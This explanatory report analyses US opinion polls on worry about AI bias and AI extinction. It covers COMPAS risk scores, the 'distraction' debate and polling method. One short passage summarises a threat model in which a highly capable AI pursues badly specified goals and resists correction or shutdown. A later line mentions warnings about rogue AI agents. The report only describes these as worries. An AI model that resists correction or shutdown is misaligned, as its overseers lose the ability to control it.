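# Worry about AI bias and worry about AI extinction in US opinion polls

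## What are the two worries, and how do polls measure them?

Pollsters have asked American adults about many dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), including lost jobs, algorithmic bias and existential risk. Algorithmic bias is the unfair treatment of some groups by an automated system, often because the system learned from skewed data. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers and campaigners disagree about which of these two dangers deserves more attention, and some hold that talk of extinction makes people care less about bias. Polls can show how many people hold each worry and whether the same people hold both, but not which danger is greater. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded.

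### Bias in the courtroom, extinction in one sentence

Risk scores used in American courts are one example of algorithmic bias. The scores estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and judges in several states see them before sentencing. COMPAS, a widely used scoring program made by the company Northpointe, based its scores on 137 questions about such things as criminal record, friends and family, but not race. For *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation published in May 2016, reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had been labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had been labelled lower risk.

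Such scores can affect sentencing. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had accepted a plea deal of a year in county jail for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. Judge James Babler saw that Zilly had a high score for future violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. The judge later cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

Northpointe rejected ProPublica's analysis. Corbett-Davies (2016) reanalysed about 5,000 of the Broward County cases for the *Washington Post* and set out the company's defence that a score meant much the same for both races. Among defendants who scored seven, for example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's can both be right, because if one group has a higher overall rate of rearrest, a score that means the same thing in both groups will generally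 label more of that group's non-reoffenders as higher-risk. Whether this counts as bias depends on the definition of fairness, and survey respondents who read the word "bias" have to supply their own.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the public debate about existential risk from AI mostly concerns extinction, though the philosopher Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. They describe two routes to extinction. People might misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen, or a system far more capable than its makers might pursue badly specified goals and resist correction, because it could not achieve any goal once shut down.

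The best-known expression of this worry is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI deserves priority worldwide, as do pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of computing's Turing Award, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Pollsters have since put the statement to the public. It contains no probability, date or mechanism, so someone can agree with it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

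### How the two worries became rivals

This dispute predates the statement. Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *Nature* that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from systems already in use in hospitals and courtrooms, and cited ProPublica's finding from earlier that year. They added that there was no agreed method for measuring how deployed systems affected people over time.

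In June 2023, weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement, *Nature*'s editors argued that the picture of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). That August, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They cited wrongful arrests and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care as harms from AI, and accused corporate laboratories of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Bender was still making the argument to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

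Crawford and Calo worried that talk of AI catastrophe would distract researchers, and *Nature*'s editors worried that it would harm regulation. Other critics worried about its effect on the public. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) proposes a psychological contrast effect, in which algorithmic bias and lost privacy seem trivial beside the annihilation of humanity. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists complain that forecasts of distant disaster, and the reporters who invite them, do the public a disservice. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call the general claim that such talk draws attention away from present harms the distraction hypothesis. Opinion surveys provide evidence about the public's attention, but they cannot show where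 research money went or what regulators neglected.

The usual reply is that nobody has to choose between the two worries. The Center for AI Safety conceded this on the day of its statement, when its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel. Brauner and Chan argued in *Time* that a doomsday risk is no reason to stop talking about present harm (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, 2023). Price adds a principle of risk management, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On this view, even a small chance of extinction deserves some attention, and sensible regulation covers both dangers.

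Swoboda and colleagues examined each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument largely unsupported. They observed that politicians had kept legislating on deepfakes and bias, and that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a simpler explanation for the boom in AI investment. They accepted, however, that some trade-off is possible. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so the paper does not come from a neutral source.

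"Why not both?" overlooks the limits on talent, funding and attention, however, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) notes in setting out the critics' case. Some of those who warn of extinction also rank the dangers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Hinton calling the prospect of machines replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". By contrast, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published a day after the statement, asks whether the threat is as pressing as a continuing pandemic, nuclear war or climate change.

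AI researchers in "safety", who are concerned with loss of control and extinction, and those in "ethics", who are concerned with bias and other present harms, mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller mapped who had written papers with whom at twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Silva classified 69,290 conference papers and counted 2,182 on safety, of which eight mentioned race. That last number is low partly because each paper went into a single class and research on discrimination was classed as ethics. The public may not divide into one group afraid of bias and another afraid of extinction, since most people don't attend AI conferences or compete for research grants.

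The names for the two worries are themselves disputed. "Near-term harms" is common shorthand for bias, loss of privacy, misinformation and job loss, while extinction is called "long-term" or "speculative". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that such labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. An AI system can be near-term on one question and long-term on another. For example, a biased system already in use could entrench inequality for generations.

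Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, object that "near-term" is the wrong label for discrimination, which will not end soon, and can make those who fight it sound short-sighted. "Long-term" may be equally wrong for loss of control, which could do serious harm within a decade. They also trace the dispute partly to disagreement over how likely uncontrollable AI is. A pollster who asks people to choose between "real" and "speculative" harms is therefore using wording that favors one side.

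### Whom to ask, and what to ask them

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, trace the difficulties of opinion research to the sample and the content of the questions. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population, for instance from a list of postal addresses, so that each person has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is cheaper and consists of volunteers who sign up to a website and answer surveys, usually for a small payment. Nobody knows what chance a given American had of ending up in such a panel, and people who like online surveys may well feel differently about technology from other Americans.

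Pollsters correct samples of either kind by weighting. If women make up 51% of adults but 60% of a sample, each woman's answer counts as 0.85 of an answer and each man's as about 1.23. Weighting corrects imbalances the pollster knows about, such as those in age, sex and education. It can't correct a panel that has the right number of older women if all of them spend much of their time online.

The margin of error measures how far a poll's result is likely to be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.1 percentage points when 1,000 people split evenly. It is 6.2 points for a subgroup of 250 and about 4.4 for a change between two polls of 1,000, so many reported shifts and party gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. Weighting usually widens the margin. For an opt-in panel,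 the formula holds only if weighting has removed every relevant difference between the volunteers and everyone else. The margin doesn't cover the effect of a slanted question in any kind of sample.

Many poll questions about AI ask respondents to rate a statement on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This can inflate the level of worry and make separate worries look linked, since a person who agrees with everything will agree both that AI is biased and that AI may end humanity. Asking for the single biggest worry makes the two look less linked than they are, because anyone who picks extinction cannot also pick bias.

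Pollsters can test how much wording matters with a split ballot, which gives random halves of the sample different versions of a question. If the two halves' answers differ by more than sampling error would explain, the wording probably affected them. With 500 people in each half and opinion split about evenly, the difference must be more than about six points.

Headline percentages cannot show whether two worries are related. Suppose 60% of adults worry about bias and 40% about extinction. The share who worry about both could be anything from zero to 40%, and would be 24% if the worries were independent. To find the actual share, researchers need each person's answers to both questions. They often summarize these paired answers as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A positive value means that people who worry more than average about one danger tend to worry more than average about the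 other, and 0 means no linear or rank-order relation. The correlation does not depend on the average level of each worry, so it would still be 1 if everybody rated bias exactly two points above extinction.

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying attitudes, called factors, that could account for the correlations among answers to a long list of questions. A question "loads" on a factor when its answers closely track that attitude. Hoes and Gilardi found that questions about existential risks and questions about immediate risks loaded on different factors, which is evidence against a single general dread of AI. Different factors can still be correlated, as height and weight are.

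### What it means for the worries to "move together"

The phrase can mean that the same people hold both worries. A single survey can test this if every respondent answers both questions and the analyst correlates the answers.

It can also mean that both worries rise and fall in the same years. To measure this, pollsters have to ask comparable samples identical questions repeatedly, because a change in wording or panel can easily look like a change in opinion.

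It can also mean that raising one worry increases or reduces the other. The most direct test of this causal claim is an experiment. Researchers show news about extinction to a random part of the sample and something else or nothing to the rest, then compare how much each group worries about bias, as Hoes and Gilardi did.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Both worries could have risen after the release of ChatGPT even if different people held them. The people most afraid of extinction could also be the most worried about bias, and a frightening headline could still lead them to rank bias lower.

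The distraction hypothesis is a causal claim, so neither a correlation nor a trend can settle it. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Google searches, which show that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. This suggests that interest didn't collapse, but it might have grown faster without that talk. Experiments are limited too, because they usually measure how worried people say they are when a researcher asks, rather than salience, which is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues. Someone may say in a survey that they are as worried about bias as ever, yet hardly think about it in a month when the news is full of stories about extinction.

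## Has American worry about AI grown since 2021?

Yes, the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to the longest-running national series on the subject. Almost all of that rise came between December 2022 and August 2023. The trend since then is less clear, because some questions show no change after 2023 while others show worry still rising in 2025 and early 2026.

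### The jump of 2023

The full series appears in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, puts the question to a probability sample whose members it surveys repeatedly. Until June 2024 all members answered online, and Pew gave tablets and data plans to those without internet at home. Most still answer online, but a few now answer by telephone. The latest wave surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

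Respondents say how they feel about the growing use of AI in everyday life. They can answer that their excitement outweighs their concern, that their concern outweighs their excitement, or that they feel both equally. The order of the first two options varies, but the mixed answer always comes last.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
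| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Fourteen points of the 15-point increase occurred in less than eight months. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. A change between two surveys the size of the latest one must exceed about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, and no yearly change after 2023 has been that large.

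Pew Research Center has changed the question's wording once. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples of what they do. Those harmless-sounding examples may have kept concern down. But the result barely changed when Pew adopted the present wording in December 2022, and concern jumped later, between two surveys with identical wording.

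The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the next survey, the public had heard about the chatbot, the open letter calling for a pause in AI training and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. A yearly poll cannot separate the effects of these events. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a separate Pew survey, found that just 18% of adults had used ChatGPT by 2023, so personal experience probably explains only a little of the jump.

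Most of the net shift came from the mixed group, which shrank by ten points between December 2022 and August 2023, while the excited group shrank by five. Few Americans were ever more excited than concerned. The mixed and concerned groups together made up 84% of adults in December 2022 and 89% in June 2026.

The question also compares concern with excitement, so a person can become "more concerned" just by losing excitement. And someone who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now badly frightened gives the same answer both times. Worry may therefore have deepened among people who were already more concerned, even though the overall share has been flat since 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also describes continued growth among adults under 30, which the overall share does not show.

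### Other signs of a plateau

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, used a stricter measure of worry. It asked people how much they worry in their daily lives about the effects AI might have on them and on society. The question is part of Pulse, a repeated survey of American adults, for which the organisation surveyed about 5,600 people between February and April 2025. The researchers adjusted the results for age, sex, income, race, education, region and party.

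In 2025, 19% of adults said they did not worry about AI at all, 37% worried "only a little bit" and 29% worried "a fair amount", which leaves about 15% who gave stronger answers. So 56% had little or no daily worry about AI, while half of adults said in a Pew Research Center survey that they were more concerned than excited about it. These results are compatible, since a person can be more concerned than excited about AI without worrying about it much from day to day.

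Rethink Priorities compared years using the probability of superiority. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person in the later survey reports more worry than a randomly chosen person in the earlier one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The values for the 2025 wave were 0.59 and 0.57 compared with two surveys from April and June 2023, a modest increase, and 0.51 compared with the previous wave, from July to September 2024. Between the 2024 and 2025 waves, the share answering "only a little bit" fell from 41% to 37%, and the share answering "a fair amount" rose from 27% to 29%. The two 2023 surveys were not part of Pulse, so differences between the samples may account for part of the increase since 2023.

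The organisation thought worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, and planned to check this in a third wave later in 2025. Familiarity has grown, as Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though some of the difference comes from a change in the question. As use spread, concern stopped rising but did not fall, at least on the Pew question.

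Polls that interview different people each time can show a false change if the second sample happens to include more worried people. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reduced this problem by surveying mostly the same people twice. It surveyed 1,330 members of a probability-based online panel in February and March 2026, then 1,320 in June and July. In total, 1,241 people took part both times, a retention rate of 93%. After weighting, the second wave had the precision of a simple random sample of about 790 people, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

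The share of respondents who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years was 41.9% in the first wave and 39.5% in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4. Comparing each person's two answers gives a narrower interval, from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. A large increase in the four months between waves is therefore very unlikely, but a small one is possible.

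Individual answers changed more than the overall result. The correlation between people's answers in the two waves was 0.64, so many people gave a different answer the second time, some gloomier and some more hopeful. Part of that change is probably carelessness or indecision, since people with no firm view of AI's next ten years still have to give an answer.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked the same panel about construction in their own area of new data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Opposition rose from 48.9% to 60.6% in the spring of 2026, so the survey was precise enough to detect a shift of that size. Over the same period, Americans did not become more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country.

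### Series that kept rising

Quinnipiac University's interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers and ask whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm. In March 2026, 55% did, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points. The 11-point rise is too large to attribute to sampling error.

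Some of the rise came from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion dropped from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%. Among those who gave an opinion, the proportion expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%, a smaller increase than in the headline figures.

The rise then stopped, with the figure at 53% in late September. A second Quinnipiac University Poll release titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as "little changed". The September poll followed what the pollsters called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", but the warnings had no visible effect on what people expected from AI in their everyday lives.

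YouGov, which surveys an opt-in panel, recorded the steepest climb. The share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June (YouGov, 2025). The June poll covered 1,112 adult citizens, with a margin of error of about four points. The 13-point total rise is well beyond what chance could produce between two polls of that size, though each individual step is close to it. YouGov titled its report on a September 2026 poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

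Other polls from the same period do not show that climb. The concerned share in the Pew Research Center series was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025, and Rethink Priorities found hardly any movement up to April 2025. YouGov's June sample may have been a little more anxious than its March sample in ways that weighting did not correct. Strong concern about four quite different dangers, from deepfakes to the loss of face-to-face contact, rose by about five points each between the two polls, as one would expect if the sample had changed. But YouGov also found that the share of workers expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%, which a generally gloomier sample would not produce.

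Probability samples, by contrast, show growing worry about jobs in the country as a whole. In August 2024, 64% of adults told Pew Research Center that they expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and by June 2026 the share was 71%. On a similar Quinnipiac University Poll question with no time limit, the share rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Workers are less worried about their own jobs, but that worry grew too. In March 2026, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. These results do not directly contradict YouGov's, because YouGov asked about the respondent's own industry and the decline it found ended in mid-2025, before most of this period.

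### Why the series disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the polls cover different periods. A series that begins in December 2024 misses the jump of 2023, and a panel that runs from February to July 2026 has no data on 2025. Where their periods overlap, the Annenberg and Quinnipiac results both show that general expectations were flat in 2026.

The Quinnipiac University Poll found an 11-point rise between roughly the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, while the Pew Research Center question moved by two points between June 2025 and June 2026, so dates do not fully explain why polls differ. Both used probability samples, which rules out volunteer panels as the cause. The most likely cause is the choice of answers. More than a third of Pew's respondents choose the mixed option, and they can keep choosing it as their worry grows, as long as something about AI still excites them.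 Quinnipiac's question offers only "more good" or "more harm." A person who uses a chatbot every day and has begun to fear for the job market could truthfully give Pew the mixed answer both times but move from "don't know" to "more harm" in Quinnipiac's poll.

A missing middle option can also create an apparent trend where there may be none. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and 16% positively, while 31% expected both equally and 13% were unsure. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, so nearly everyone picked a side. Comparing the two polls would suggest that pessimism rose by 17 points in eight months, but also that optimism rose by 26. Both apparent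 increases come largely from people who had no middle answer to choose in the second poll.

Even a single pollster can get opposite results by changing a few words. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests campaign messages for Democrats, surveyed Americans online in early 2026. When it asked about AI's long-term impact on "society as a whole", pessimists outnumbered optimists by 39% to 18%. When it asked about "the future development of Artificial Intelligence", optimists were slightly ahead, by 44% to 41%. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports both results. The second question may have led people to think about how good the technology will get rather than whether they will like its consequences.

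The share of Americans who count as worried about AI depends just as much on the threshold. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 80% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, but only 38% were very concerned. Pew, which asks people to weigh concern against excitement, puts the share at 52%. On Rethink Priorities' question about daily life, about 44% said in 2025 that they worried at least a fair amount.

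General questions also combine hopes and fears that may change separately. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security and 58% expected it to harm employment, but 57% expected it to help medical research. Fewer than half expected a negative effect on the country overall. If fear for jobs grows while hope for medicine remains strong, answers to the general question may barely change. Worry about bias or extinction could likewise have grown since 2023 without raising the share who say they are worried about AI in general.

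The share of adults who think AI is advancing too quickly has also looked steady, though it might have been expected to rise with the news. Gottfried and colleagues report that 63% of adults told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. The two polls show no sign of a summer surge, but they are only roughly comparable, because 16% of the Pew respondents said they were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three substantive answers covered almost everyone.

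### Where AI ranks among political issues

In the ranking of issues by importance that Blue Rose Research published in early 2026, AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year, but it was still only 29th out of 39. It had started near the bottom, so it had plenty of room to rise. The firm argues that voters don't think of AI as a separate issue, and see it as part of a cost-of-living crisis in which the rich write the rules. That fits its finding that 79% were concerned about the government having no plan to protect workers from AI, though the firm's business is developing messages that win votes for Democrats.

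The same survey work shows how easily a question can make the issue seem more important. Blue Rose Research found that 52% were concerned about themselves or a family member losing a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned when the question specified losing that job because of AI. Fewer people should fear losing a job to AI than losing one for any reason. Mentioning AI seems to have brought to mind a worry that people would not otherwise have counted.

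Open-ended questions avoid such prompting. In July 2026, Pew asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates in their district discuss. *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 29% named something economic, including 15% who named the cost of living. Government ethics and reform came next with 9%, followed by immigration with 7% and health care with 5%. AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

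Far more people name AI as an important issue when they can choose from a list. Hardly anyone had volunteered it three months earlier, but in an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, 35% counted it among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). More respondents chose the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). They could choose as many issues as they liked, so the 35% includes people who considered other issues much more important than AI.

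Other pollsters ranked the top issues in much the same order that month. In a Pew survey, 84% of registered voters said the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, health care and the Iran war led in Gallup's October poll (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

Gallup's list included data-center construction, which 30% of registered voters rated extremely important to their vote for Congress, EconoTimes reports. The figure for the Iran war was 47%. Opinion also moved most clearly on data centers during 2026. Besides the 12-point rise in the Annenberg panel, opposition to an AI data center in the respondent's community rose from 65% in March, in the year's first Quinnipiac University Poll, to 72% in September. In March, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs as a reason, 64% water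 use and 41% noise. A voter can hold these local grievances without having a view on biased algorithms or human extinction.

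## How many Americans fear that AI could end humanity?

Published poll results range from 4% to 73%, mostly because pollsters have asked very different questions. In April 2023, 4% of adults told Rethink Priorities that AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. In September 2026, 73% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about future AI threatening human survival. YouGov has asked the same question about extinction since 2023, and 46% were concerned in April 2023, compared with 45% in April 2026.

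Other polls fall in between. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In September 2026, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

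| Answer | Poll | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| AI is one of up to three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
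| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, via Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
| AI is very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity | Yahoo News/YouGov, via SmarterArticles, October 2025 | 53% |
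| There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico, via The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 63% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |

Five of these ten figures date from April 2023, and they range from 4% to 46%. Opinion did not change that much within a month. Rethink Priorities and YouGov used different samples, which may explain a few percentage points, but most of the gap must come from what they asked people to do. The figures are low when people rank AI against other dangers, middling when they judge how likely it is to end humanity, and high when they say how concerned they are.

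### Ranking AI against other dangers

Rethink Priorities' 4% is so low partly because respondents could choose only one cause. Someone who thought AI would quite possibly end humanity, but that nuclear war was more likely to, had to leave AI out. YouGov let respondents pick up to three causes in a poll of 1,128 adult citizens from 14 to 16 August 2025. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid or meteor (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" was fifth with 16%.

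The answers to both questions show only where AI ranks among the dangers on the pollster's list, not how worried people are. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still pick the cause they consider most likely, and 3% of YouGov's respondents picked a zombie apocalypse.

AI had also come fifth in April 2023, when YouGov asked about nine threats separately. People could express concern about as many as they liked, and the percentages were much higher than in the later poll. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and two-thirds about a world war doing so, compared with 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change and 46% for AI. The AI figure was almost three times the one in the later poll, which used a different list of threats.

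Weakly held worries seem to account for much of that difference. In 2023, 25% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, but only 2% put one among their three likeliest causes in 2025. The figure for nuclear war fell much less, from 66% to 55%. AI fell from 46% to 16%, which is proportionally between the two and suggests that many people will express concern about AI when a pollster raises it but would not have thought of it first. YouGov also found that one in ten Americans were concerned about all nine threats, including aliens. They account for about ten of AI's 46 points, and their answers are weak evidence of concern about AI in particular.

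### How likely people think extinction is

Answers depend heavily on the time limit in the question. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 9% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 44% thought extinction from AI at least "somewhat likely", which is an easier threshold to meet than "moderately likely". YouGov's article on the poll mentions no time limit.

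YouGov asked one sample how likely the human race was to end, from any cause, within different periods. Only 18% thought this at least somewhat likely in the next decade, but 51% did for the next thousand years. A headline that leaves out the period can therefore make a distant worry sound immediate.

Probably few respondents had a considered forecast in mind. In the same poll, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 51% expected humanity to end in the next millennium from any cause. Another 19% were unsure whether it would, which could explain the gap if nearly all of them thought nuclear weapons were a likely cause. It seems simpler to suppose that people often say "somewhat likely" when they mean little more than that they can imagine it happening.

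Two more recent polls also asked whether AI was likely to cause extinction or destruction. Yahoo News and YouGov got 53% in October 2025, and The Argument later got 27%, so rising alarm cannot explain the difference. Yahoo's figure combines "somewhat" and "very" likely, and its question was about destroying "humanity", which some people may take to mean the collapse of civilisation. The Argument asked about extinction and polled only registered voters. Any of these differences could have affected the results, but two polls are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

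Questions about "risk" set yet another threshold. In Politico's poll, 17% called it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% does not think it likely but could reasonably call it a significant risk, just as most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The finding that 63% of adults see at least a moderate risk is therefore consistent with only 27% of voters calling extinction likely.

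Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seldom treat it as a pressing political issue. In the survey that Jain describes, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. About 2% thought extinction from AI was likely and named AI as a top issue, while 25% thought it was likely but did not name AI. SmarterArticles notes a similar mismatch in the Yahoo survey, where 85% of people who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

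The voters may not believe what they told the pollster. They may believe it but expect the end to come long after the next election, or think that no politician can do anything about it. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* compared such results with a survey in which more than half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, although support for Europe's green parties had not surged. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that the pattern isn't unique to AI.

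### Concern mixes likelihood with severity

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Their answers depend on both how likely they think extinction is and how bad they think it would be. A parent who puts the chance at one in a thousand may be very concerned, because everyone they know would die if it happened. A retired person who expects AI to wipe out humanity in 300 years may not be concerned at all. A high level of concern therefore does not mean that many people expect extinction.

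Another contributor to the same forum thread accepted that YouGov was a reputable pollster but thought this wording probably biased the results. The objection is fair if journalists treat concern as a forecast, but weaker if the aim is to find out how people feel, since a small chance of a terrible outcome is a good reason for concern.

YouGov's figures from April 2023 show that people can think a cause of extinction is likely without being concerned about it. While 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 42% were concerned about one, perhaps because some believers don't dread it. For AI the totals were almost the same, with 44% calling extinction likely and 46% concerned about it, but the same people did not necessarily give both answers. Only 10% thought it impossible for AI to end the human race, so many people could have thought it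 unlikely and still been concerned.

Naming a cause also raises concern. Early in that poll, before any threat was mentioned, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity must also fear that humanity will end, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. YouGov attributes the result to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than the general event that includes it. Blue Rose Research found the same pattern when it asked about losing a job to AI.

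Something similar may have happened in early 2026. In February and March, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% said the same about AI. Because AI is only one technology, the broader question should have produced the higher figure, but the four-point gap is small enough to be chance.

Smaller changes to a question have mattered much less. At the start of April 2023, YouGov put its extinction question to 20,810 adults, just after asking about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development. The pause question mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and readers objected that the two earlier questions had primed people to worry. From 7 to 11 April, YouGov surveyed another 1,000 adult citizens without those two questions, asked about eight other threats as well, and put the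 concern question only to those who had not called extinction from AI impossible. In both polls 46% were concerned, including 19% who were very concerned in the first and 18% in the second.

That second survey also used a split ballot to test three wordings of a question about the proposed pause, each shown to roughly 330 people. Support was 57% when YouGov only described a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 61% when it cited the technology leaders who wanted one, and 60% when it also gave their critics' arguments. Differences of less than about seven points could be due to chance. The added arguments may have had some effect, but a much smaller one than asking people to rate each cause of extinction separately instead of choosing one.

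In 2023, 59% of Americans polled by Rethink Priorities agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Far fewer, 22%, had told the same organisation that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. The two results are compatible because the statement is about priorities and gives no probability, though people's tendency to agree with survey statements probably added to the 59%.

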